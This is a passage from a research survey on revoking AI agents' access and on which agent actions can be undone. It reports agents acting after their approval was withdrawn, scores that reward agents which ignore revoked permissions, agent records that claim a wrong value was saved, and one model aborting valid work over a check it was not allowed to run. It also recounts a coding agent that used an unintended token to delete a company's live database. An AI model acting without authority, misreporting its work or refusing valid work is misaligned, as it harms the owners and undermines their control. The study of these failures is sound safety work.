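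By default, the engine keeps at most 100 saved copies, for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest first and an agent overwrites 101 files in an hour, the first copy would be gone by the end of that hour. The time left for a repair could therefore depend more on how many files the agent overwrites than on the 30-day limit.

Fokou states the principle that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible". That domain excludes sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services, and Fokou recommends that a human approve such irreversible actions in advance. The paper's evaluation measured how well the system blocked harmful actions (it blocked 277 of 280 attacks with its default settings) but didn't test how well the saved copies worked.

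*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the files in an agent's workspace and the agent's context at each step. An agent that gets stuck can itself restore both to an earlier point, with a short summary of what it tried. On 82 engineering tasks, two OpenAI models completed more tasks this way than by carrying on, starting again, or having another system review each action for safety. The results concern an agent finishing its own work, which is easier to rewind than work other people have started to use. Rewinding also can't undo network requests or anything else outside the workspace files.

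An undo feature can miss some of an agent's changes, even changes to files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rewind feature in its coding agent, Claude Code, reverses the agent's direct edits to files but not changes it makes to them by running shell commands. Whether the same change to a file can be undone could therefore depend on which tool the agent used.

Snapshots can justify a low $q$ for changes to local files, but not for payments or messages, so an agent that can take both kinds of action needs a separate estimate of $q$ for each kind.

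### When revocation removes the means of repair

None of these experiments tested whether an agent's work can be repaired after its access is withdrawn, and Waghmare and Sufi list access revocation among the things they didn't test. Their conditions for exact restoration suggest that withdrawing an agent's access can remove the means of undoing what it did, if the agent alone holds the saved state or the authority needed for a repair. This is an inference from their work, not one of their findings.

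Suppose a maintenance agent rewrites 400 customer records at 9:10 and keeps the old versions in temporary storage that belongs to its session. At 9:30, the company notices that the new records are wrong. The agent could still write the old versions back. If the company revokes the agent's access by ending the session, and this deletes the storage when there is no other backup, the revocation makes a reversible change irreversible. If the old versions survive in an account that only the agent could open, an administrator might be able to recover them, but the change has moved from R1 to R3.

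In the browser experiment, drafts that a page had saved locally survived a restart in the same browser profile but didn't appear in a new, isolated one. A company that deletes an agent's browser profile when it revokes access could lose such drafts.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that a record of the agent's actions isn't enough for a repair. The experiments included lost acknowledgements, where a server carries out a request but the confirmation never reaches the agent. For example, the agent may send a payment again because it doesn't know whether the first one went through. Revoking access in the middle of a request could leave a company with the same uncertainty.

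One of the recovery methods tested kept a local journal of the agent's calls, but could not inspect the remote system and had no list of actions that would reverse each call. Among trials of tasks the agent could complete when nothing went wrong, this method recovered in 44%, compared with 43% for simply retrying. Across all trials, it produced duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 52%, compared with 53% for retrying. There were no duplicates on the three services that could recognise a repeated request by a key attached to it.

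Sah and colleagues ran this comparison on 12 tasks with two small language models. They defined recovery as finishing the task without duplicates, not as undoing it. The results don't show what would happen after a real revocation. But someone who took over from a revoked agent with only its log would, like the journal method, have no view of the remote system and no way to reverse the calls.

A company can avoid much of the problem by keeping the saved copies, and the authority to restore them, outside the agent's control, as Fokou's design does for local files. Revoking the agent's access then stops further changes without preventing repair. If the company hasn't done this, it could first remove the agent's write permission, then copy its saved state, and then end the session. But that takes time, and if the agent is sending money to strangers, it is probably better to cut off all access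 at once.

In the supplier example, $q$ was the same however access ended, but here revocation raises $q$. A tenure discount would lower the estimate of the agent's power because its access is revocable, even though revoking that access makes the agent's choice more likely to last.

After an agent's access is revoked, another agent may have to repair its error, and the repair's success could depend on what the record contains about that error. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents partway through a planning task, after they had saved a wrong value, and had a different model take over. The new model got 66% of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries right when it had a truthful note that described the error and gave the correct value, and 51% when it had an equally long note with no useful content.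 Some of that gain may come just from being given an answer, since the wrong value was usually among the entries that counted.

The researchers also rewrote the history so that the earlier agent appeared to have entered the correct value, but left the wrong value in place. The new model's score fell to 44%, from 50% with the original history, possibly because it treated the entry as finished and left it alone.

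Some records were also misleading without having been rewritten. In the runs that supplied these tasks, in 393 of the 1,074 cases where an agent declared the work finished, a wrong value remained that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as saved. After revoking an agent's access, a company needs to check the affected systems directly, because the agent's record may show a successful action where there is an error to repair.

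## Experiments on agents whose approval is withdrawn during a task

Revocation is most useful before an action takes effect, because then nobody has to repair anything. To stop the action, the system has to check the agent's authority after the owner withdraws approval. If it checks only before the withdrawal, the action can still succeed.

### Between the check and the commit point

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that reads a valid approval and prepares a software deployment. The owner then revokes that approval, the only one the agent had. When the agent submits its request, the service confirms that the software, destination and specification are unchanged, so it deploys the software and reports success.

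The service's check is meant to stop requests based on out-of-date information about the target. But the approval can change while the target stays the same. Security researchers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use".

Suppose an accounting agent schedules 40 supplier payments of $500 over a day. The company's payment system sends ten of them at noon and is due to send the other 30 at 6 p.m. At 5 p.m. the company revokes the agent's authority. If the system checks that authority only when the agent schedules a payment, all 40 payments go out, totaling $20,000. If it checks again as it sends each payment, revocation stops the last 30, worth $15,000. In both cases, revocation doesn't recover the $5,000 sent at noon.

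The agent can move four times as much money through the system that checks only once. A tenure discount would be the same for both systems, because the agent's access ends at 5 p.m. in each.

Deployed products have had similar failures. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, whose vendors have since fixed all the reported flaws. In five cases, an approval stayed usable after something it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so the collection shows that such failures happen but gives little evidence of how common they are.

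### How models respond to a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice that their authority had changed and act on it. Five models worked through 18 tasks that required them to read records, prepare a change and then write it. Their instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through, usually just after the agent had prepared its change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions.

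In some runs the agent got no signal. In others it received a factual notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for checking the status of its authority at any time. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority on a service that didn't check for it. Each model had 36 runs per column.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
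| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 answered | 0 of 23 answered | 17 of 27 answered |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable 5 has smaller denominators because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study, under a cybersecurity category that also covers harmless security work. The API refused every run of three tasks and none of six others. The remaining runs are therefore a selected group, and ranking Fable 5 against the other models on them would be risky.

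The "no signal" column overstates how badly the models did. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools could not have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task necessarily acted without authority. In the other 14, rereading the records or waiting for a step to finish would have revealed it. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in 8 of those 14 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable 5 did so in 6 of its 11 answered runs.

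Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of a timely notice by comparing pairs of runs that were identical until the owner's change, which excluded runs that had already diverged for other reasons. The notice reduced unauthorised completions from 17 to 0 in 20 pairs for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 29 to 0 in 34 pairs for Sonnet 5.5. Much of Qwen's poor result comes from timing, because in 12 of its 15 unauthorised completions it had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

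The status tool helped only when an agent queried it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 12.

Sometimes the model has no chance to respond to a change. In one widely used agent framework, once a person approves a pending action, the framework carries it out without going back to the model or rereading the current state. When Santos-Grueiro had the owner change something in that interval, the framework still carried out all 28 pending writes. A version with an added check refused all 28.

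Models relied on to stop themselves can also stop when they should proceed. In a separate experiment, each model saw records with the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort each one without investigating further. Gemma and Sonnet 5.5 committed none of the 215 records marked invalid, and GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4. But GPT-5.6 Sol also aborted all 54 valid records, citing a further check that the experiment didn't allow, and Sonnet 5.5 aborted 32 of them. Qwen committed every valid record, but also 207 of the invalid ones.

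The tasks were synthetic, and each ran once per condition, so these counts do not show how often agents in use would fail. They suggest that telling an agent about a revocation can make unauthorised action much less likely. That is a reason to lower an estimate of risk, but the agent has the same power as before if the service would still accept its request.

### Good work without permission

The coding experiment used OpenHands, an open platform for software agents. Agents fixed two real bugs from the history of Requests, a Python library, then tested their code and published it. In some runs, after the agent had read the approval for the production release, the owner revoked it without telling the agent.

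When the release service checked only that its target was unchanged, all 12 production releases by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 went through even though their approval had been revoked. When the service also checked at the commit point that approval was still valid, no release with revoked approval went through, and the 12 releases with valid approval still succeeded. Qwen and Gemma mostly ran into errors or step limits before publishing anything, so their runs provide little evidence about either check.

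None of the three successful models queried the status of its approval before first trying to publish, though the instructions gave a command for doing so. This is more informative than the unsurprising finding that revoked releases go through when the service doesn't check approval. After the protected service refused them, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 runs, as the instructions directed, and stopped in one.

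All the code that these three models published passed its tests, including the unauthorised releases, so someone who judged the agents only by code quality would not have noticed a problem.

Santos-Grueiro found the same result on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, after adding a revocable permission to three tasks: an address change, a return and a cancellation. When the permission disappeared just before the first change to the database, four of the models made the change anyway in all three runs. The official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit because it checks only the final database. When the models could see that the permission was gone, they did not change the database and got no credit.

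τ-bench wasn't designed to test revocation, but an agent that ignores a withdrawn permission can clearly outscore one that respects it. Developers who choose between agents by such a score could end up favouring the wrong one.

### Checking authority at the commit point

The remedy that Santos-Grueiro proposes is commit-time authorisation. In plain steps, it works like this:

1. The agent submits the exact change it wants to make, including the target, the operation and the content.
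2. The service collects current evidence from whoever is responsible for it. There must be a live approval for that exact change, the facts behind the approval must still hold, and any earlier steps must be complete. Nobody may have cancelled the branch of work that the change belongs to.
3. The service checks that all this evidence belongs to the same approval.
4. It makes the final check and applies the change in one indivisible operation. If the evidence is incomplete or out of date, it refuses, unless another complete approval covers the change.

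Step 3 prevents a system from allowing an edit when no single approval is both live and for the current version. Suppose one manager approves an edit to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone updates the ticket to version 8, and another manager approves the edit for that version but then withdraws the approval. A system that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version would find both, even though nobody currently approves the edit to version 8.

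Step 4 matters because the owner can still withdraw approval between a recheck and the write. Santos-Grueiro tested this with one service holding the approval and another holding the ticket. A recheck just before the write caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but it missed the withdrawal in all 15 runs where the owner acted between the recheck and the write.

Two separate services can't easily act in one indivisible operation, so the design uses a short reservation. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact change, and the ticket service uses up the permit as it writes the change. Selecting and checking the evidence added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, both on a desktop and on cloud machines.

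The drawback is that a reservation can remain usable after the owner revokes the original approval. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the reservation remained usable until tick 12. Likewise, a payment agent with a ten-second reservation for $8,000 could make that payment up to ten seconds after losing all its other access. It couldn't raise the amount, pay someone else or pay twice.

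Shorter reservations narrow this gap, but a limit that is too short blocks legitimate work. When 16 workers shared one client program, the median delay between issuing a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost none met a 100-millisecond limit. Giving each worker its own process cut the median delay to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% finished in time. Stopping an action immediately would require reservations that the owner can revoke, or close coordination between the two services.

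Reservations make the remaining power easier to calculate. If every payment has to use one, an agent whose access is revoked can still send at most the total value of its unexpired reservations. This limit holds only if no payment can bypass the service and the service's policy lists every fact that matters.

In 42 runs per model on the protected version of the service, the agent still had a legitimate way to continue after a refusal, such as completing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol found such a way in 30 of these runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did in 16.

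### Delegated agents and queued work

An agent can leave work behind in places that its own credential doesn't control. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list scheduled jobs, queued messages, sub-agents with their own credentials and operations that an outside service has already prepared. In one example, a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. A remote worker then picks up a queued message and completes the task anyway.

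In this solution, the authority that issued the original grant first stops anyone from creating new permissions under it. Each service that could still commit an action then blocks the old grant. Work may continue only if a separate, current grant covers it.

They compared these measures on actions that an agent had already scheduled. When they only cancelled the task, the scheduled action still took effect in both runs. It also took effect in the single run where they stopped new permissions but didn't block the old grant at the service. When they did both, the service rejected the action in both runs, and did so again after a restart. The services were simulated on a local machine, so the results show how the mechanism works but not how commercial services behave.

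Zhu and Wang say the procedure accounts for actions that took effect before the block but doesn't undo them. If a service can't report what it has done, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change it to success.

A revocation message can also arrive without stopping all of an agent's tool calls. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways, programs that decide whether an agent's tool calls may reach files and databases. Two receivers were each responsible for passing revocations to four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. In every repetition, 112 of 225 calls still took effect. After the researchers restored the link, none of the calls in a new set took effect.

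The figure of 112 reflects the experiment's design, since the isolated gateways handled exactly that many calls. It does not measure how often such links fail in practice. Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent that chose each call after seeing the result of the last. When revocation reached every gateway, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways denied them all. When a link was missing, it made 344 further calls. The gateways allowed them all, and 145 changes took effect. The agent completed few of its tasks correctly in any condition, so these results are evidence of what revoked agents can still change but do not show how much useful work they do.

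Liu and colleagues compared ways of deciding when a revocation is complete, using eight cases. Treating it as complete once the receivers had stored it was wrong in seven cases. Waiting for every gateway to confirm it was still wrong in five, for example because a forbidden call had already taken effect. A company that treats an agent's tenure as over once its dashboard shows "revoked" may therefore underestimate that tenure.

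It also isn't always clear which agents should lose access. Two of the same researchers examine this problem in *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026). Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent each authorise a records agent, which in turn authorises a mail agent. If the company withdraws only the scheduling agent's authorisation, the records agent still has a valid one from billing, so cutting off everything downstream would wrongly stop both the records and mail agents. Conversely, the mail agent would wrongly keep its access if its only authority came through the withdrawn link but it belonged to another organisation and the company revoked access only within its own systems.

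Where any one valid chain of authorisation is enough, the agents that should lose access after the removal of a link $e$ from a network $G$ are

$$\mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

Here $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents that a trusted source authorises, directly or through others. The formula selects the agents for which every chain of authorisation passed through $e$. It must be applied to simultaneous revocations together. If scheduling and billing both withdraw their authorisation, handling each withdrawal separately would leave the records agent active, because the other link would still seem to authorise it.

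The researchers replayed recorded workflows from an agent framework, and the formula preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases where a simple cascade would have cut it off. They don't address how quickly revocations travel. Their work complicates the measurement of power because how long a shared agent keeps its access depends on everyone who authorises it, and one principal's revocation may not end that access.

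Current systems seem poorly prepared for approval to be withdrawn during a task. *Always-On Agents* found that the work it surveyed had mechanisms for granting and checking an agent's permissions but almost none for revoking them as circumstances change. In the design proposed by *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), the system would mark all delegated permissions invalid, stop new work and report any agents it couldn't reach. It would also record how long the revocation took to spread and which actions finished before it did, and would call in a person if the revocation took longer than a declared limit.

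### Requests with an unknown outcome

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. The table applies their distinctions to a purchase.

| State of the purchase | What revoking the agent's access does |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't sent the order | Prevents it, if the supplier's system or the company's checks authority |
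| The agent has sent the order, but the supplier hasn't processed it | Nothing by itself; the supplier has to cooperate |
| The connection timed out and nobody knows the outcome | Blocks another attempt, but doesn't settle whether the order went through |
| The supplier has accepted the order | Nothing |

Revoking an agent's access to information likewise stops only further reading. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that recipients may already have stored a user's data when the user withdraws consent, and that another agent may keep acting as if the user still consented.

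Unknown outcomes are especially hard to handle when agents share a limit. Suppose a company authorises the purchase of one pump, and its agent delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. The company can end up with two pumps even if both agents stay within their own limits. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent should have to reserve the single purchase in one indivisible step before ordering, so that the other agent cannot reserve it too.

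Retries can also break the limit, even if the supplier's system recognises repeated orders. An agent that gets no reply may change its plan, perhaps by splitting the order or switching suppliers, so the new request no longer matches the old one.

If the company revokes the agent's access before it knows the outcome of the order, it should count the pump against the limit until the supplier confirms what happened. An estimate of the agent's power should also include unresolved payments. If three $8,000 payments are unresolved when the company revokes access, as much as $24,000 may already have left the account.

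## Observations of agents and tools in use

Experiments can show that an agent may leave damage behind after its access is revoked, but not how often agents in ordinary use take irreversible actions or how many such actions are open to them. These two quantities can differ greatly. A maintenance agent that could delete every backup at any time might spend its hour of access tidying log files and take no irreversible action. Another agent might send 5,000 thank-you emails, each irreversible on a strict scale, and have very little power. Records of agents' actions help to estimate risk, but measuring power requires data on the actions available to them.

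### Irreversible actions that agents took

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on actions taken. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its Claude models. A tool call is a single request by a model to use a tool, such as to run a command or send an email. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, which would be roughly 8,000 calls in the sample. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

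An action can be irreversible without being mistaken or harmful. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which is usually what the company wanted to send.

Claude made all these classifications by reading each call along with the instructions and conversation that led to it. Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, but they checked the method against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds. We can't infer from this whether the 0.8% is too high or too low.

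Some of the actions may also have been simulated. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. A simulated trade has no lasting effect outside the test, so counting it as irreversible would make the figure too high.

Judging each call on its own could make the figure too low. Suppose an agent reads a confidential price list and then opens a web page whose address contains the prices. Each call looks like ordinary reading, but together they disclose the list to whoever runs the page. Waghmare and Sufi found this pattern when they replayed recorded benchmark runs against different approval rules. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule based only on whether a call read or wrote something would have paused that action in 18 of them. A rule that also tracked whether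 the agent had already read data would have paused it in all 29. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating web retrieval as a possible leak.

The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose a coding agent makes 300 reversible calls to finish one job, and an email agent makes three calls to finish another, the last of which sends a message. About 0.3% of the calls (one in 303) are irreversible, but one of the two jobs includes an irreversible action. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, so the 0.8% figure may be a poor estimate for agents in sales or finance.

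Combining the three percentages does not show how many irreversible actions happened without a human. Multiplying 0.8% by the 27% of calls without human involvement gives about 0.2%, but this assumes that people are involved in irreversible actions as often as in others. The true share could be anywhere between zero and 0.8%. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, but complex tasks are not necessarily the ones with irreversible steps.

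Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a later study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, grew from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The study doesn't repeat the count of irreversible actions.

### Irreversible actions open to agents

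Evidence on the actions available to agents comes mostly from tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as a tool for reading a calendar or issuing refunds. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers.

| Draft label | Tools | Share of all tools | Share of tools that change anything |
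|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% | – |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% | 19.2% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% | 56.7% |

About a fifth of the tools, and more than half of those that change anything, are labelled "irreversible". These labels are drafts, and Sufi, who reviewed some of them, disagreed with about half of those. Waghmare and Sufi caution that the counts are not rates of irreversible behaviour.

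The 21.5% is a share of tools and Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of calls, so the two figures are compatible. Suppose an agent has five tools, one of which sends payments, and four of its 500 calls in a week are payments. Then 20% of its tools are irreversible and 0.8% of its calls are. The two samples also cover different software, and the registry starts from the broadest effect a tool can have. A database tool that accepts any command may therefore count as irreversible even if an agent uses it only to look things up.

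Counting an agent's tools reveals least about its power when the tools are general-purpose. A command line counts as one tool, but an agent can use it to delete files, publish code or send data to a stranger. An agent with only a command line could have more power than one with 50 narrow tools. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of more than 28 million tool calls by coding agents on the software-hosting site GitHub, classes 37.4% of the calls as interaction with a command line.

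The number of "action" tools, which let agents modify something outside themselves, is growing quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK's AI Security Institute. Action tools made up 36% of them, and their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

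These figures only partly measure irreversible authority. Editing a file counts as an action even if a backup exists. Download counts record installations rather than tool calls, and were available for only about a fifth of the servers. Stein suggests that future work could sort actions by how reversible they are.

People and programs often hold far more authority than they use. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but if agents have similarly excessive permissions, their logged actions would be only a small part of what they could have done.

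### Tools that run without asking

An agent has less power to act alone if a person has to approve its irreversible actions. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents need this approval by default to use destructive tools, defined as those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Either the server that offers the tool or the application that runs the agent could ask a person first.

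Researchers who sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default. The researchers then paired each sampled destructive tool with each of the 25 applications among these 41, and found that 60.7% of the pairs would run without any enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowered this share to 47.5%.

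Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that 80% of calls had a safeguard and 73% had some human involvement. Yao and colleagues count every application equally, however many people use it, and look only at default settings. Anthropic counts calls, which reflect whatever settings people chose, and also accepts restricted permissions as a safeguard. A person who types an instruction may also count as involved without approving a particular payment.

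Users also loosen the defaults. Claude Code normally asks for approval of each action, but Anthropic found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Automatic approval lets the agent do more on its own, although its credentials and the length of its access stay the same.

According to Yao and colleagues, if every application asked before using any tool not marked as safe, the share of unapproved pairs would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that the researchers' software had flagged as possibly destructive but weren't, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users who are asked about so many harmless tools may stop reading the prompts.

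### From one call to a hundred

Agents make many calls, so the chance of an irreversible action during a session can be much higher than the 0.8% rate per call. If calls were independent, the chance of at least one irreversible action in $n$ calls would be $1-0.992^n$. The table gives this chance for some session lengths from the studies above.

| Calls | Roughly what this represents | Chance of at least one irreversible action |
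|---|---|---|
| 10 | Average number of actions after one prompt in Claude Code | 8% |
| 40 | Four such prompts, a typical session | 27% |
| 46 | Average GitHub session in *AgentLogs* with a non-empty log | 31% |
| 100 | A long chain of actions | 55% |

Real calls are not independent, so these percentages are only an illustration. An agent with read-only tools cannot change anything, however many calls it makes, while an agent that answers customers' emails may do something irreversible on every job. Within a session, one call also affects the next. An agent that has misread a supplier's name may send every payment in a batch to the wrong account, and an agent that gets an error message may try the same payment again.

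Suppose 100 sessions of 100 calls include 80 irreversible actions in total, or 0.8% of calls. If one agent sending a newsletter took all 80 in a single session, only 1% of sessions would include an irreversible action. If no session had more than one, 80% would. Treating calls as independent gives 55%, but the call rate alone is consistent with any share from 1% to 80%. Narrowing that range requires linking calls into sessions, which Anthropic says it can't reliably do for its public API.

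### How long agents work at a time

Anthropic can measure how long each Claude Code turn lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

If each of these turns were treated as the agent's whole tenure, discounting power by length of tenure would make almost every agent look powerless. Under the same share-of-a-year weighting as before, an agent that could irrevocably send $50,000 would score about 7 cents for a 45-second turn and $4.28 for a 45-minute turn, even though it could send the full sum in either.

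The discount would also make a faster agent appear less powerful. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models generates output 2.5 times as fast. If a whole turn sped up by that much, the agent would do the same work in 18 seconds instead of 45, and its score would fall by 60%.

Turn length is only a rough measure of how long an agent has access, because the agent keeps its credentials when a turn ends and the user can start another turn a few seconds later. Anthropic's later study found about four turns in a typical session, and reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that most let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted earlier, which suggests that those permissions outlast a single turn.

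These figures probably also omit long unattended runs. The turn lengths come from interactive sessions, and the later study excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

Interruptions are the closest thing in these data to revocation during a task. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). These figures do not show whether users stepped in before or after a commit point. With an average of ten actions per prompt, an agent on automatic approval may have done most of its work by the time someone reacts.

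### What public documents reveal about repair

Public documents about agent systems give outsiders little basis for estimating how much of an agent's work people could undo. In Shi and DiFranzo's audit of 63 such documents, a description of recovery or rollback was clear in 2, partial in 38, unclear in 20, explicitly missing in 2 and not applicable in 1. Both clear descriptions were in the 46 research papers, not in the other 17 documents, which included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

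The standard was fairly lenient. A document passed if it described a way to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an effect outside the agent. Retrying the task didn't count. Many of the partial cases covered only local repairs, such as a snapshot that restores files but does not retract a notification already sent to someone else.

One person coded the documents, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with enough detail about how the systems run, so the result is not a rate for deployed agents. A typical public description of an agent is less detailed and probably includes even less about repair.

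In the supplier example, the agent's share of a permanent holder's advantage ranged from 0.02 to 1, depending on $q$. Someone who knows an agent's tools and the length of its access, but nothing about recovery, can't tell where in that range the agent's share falls.

### Measuring irreversible authority directly

A direct measurement would start from what agents are permitted to do instead of what they have done. For each agent, a company would record which credentials are valid, which operations each service would accept, what limits apply and which actions need someone's approval. It would also record who could undo each effect, how much money or work that would take, and until when it would be possible.

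The company would have to sample agents at random moments rather than their calls. A sample of calls like Anthropic's, however large, would never include an agent that had permission for a year to delete a database but made no calls.

Permissions also can't simply be added up. Suppose an agent holds three payment tokens for $8,000 each, all drawing on an account with $10,000 and no overdraft. The tokens total $24,000, but the agent can send only $10,000. Permissions that look modest separately, such as reading customer records and posting on a website, can also be dangerous together. The data must therefore show which permissions share a limit and which become more dangerous in combination.

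Tools don't currently supply most of this information. MCP lets developers add hints to a tool, for instance that it is read-only or may be destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no such hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Where hints exist, they can be too coarse. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints on 481 tools into their own classes, and the result disagreed with their draft labels for 118 of them. These included every tool labeled "compensable", because no combination of hints corresponded to that class.

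Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, reached a similar conclusion from 98,291 tools in the official registry. They describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at once, and both bookings succeed. It then cancels the hotel because the total is too high, but the flight is non-refundable. A hint that both tools change an outside system would not show that only one booking can be cancelled. Trofimov and Novikov argue that tools should declare such things in advance, including whether an action can be compensated, whether it can be held before it takes effect, and how to find out afterwards if it happened.

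Declarations would still need testing. A company could ask each service whether it would accept a given request, without having it carried out, and could rehearse repairs on copies of its data. With such records for enough agents, researchers could check whether agents with brief access also tend to have little irreversible authority. They might find the reverse. In the leasing scheme of Parkinson and colleagues, more dangerous permissions have shorter leases. If companies do the same, a tenure discount would lower the estimate most for the agents that can do the most lasting damage.

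## Case reports of lasting damage done through limited access

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, says in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway kept PocketOS's backups on the same volume (roughly, a virtual disk) as the database, so they were deleted too.

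The agent had been given routine work in a test environment, but it went beyond that and used a Railway access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. Crane writes that he had no idea the token could also delete live data. He also says Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists four levels of access and says this token had the broadest, though he concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

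Withdrawing the agent's permissions for the test environment wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the token wasn't covered by them. An estimate of an agent's power therefore has to include every working credential it could find, as well as the ones its principal meant it to have.

A shorter-lived token might have prevented the damage. Abdelwahab describes the token as long-lived, and if it had expired an hour after someone used it to set up a domain, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. Short tenure is worth having because it leaves fewer usable old credentials for an agent to find, but it doesn't help once the agent has one that still works.

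### From permanent loss to full recovery

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of people who came to collect their cars, because PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy of its database. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the call had wiped out months of data, including backups.

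Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, says that Crane announced on the Sunday that the data had been recovered. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of their making contact with each other. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. He explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

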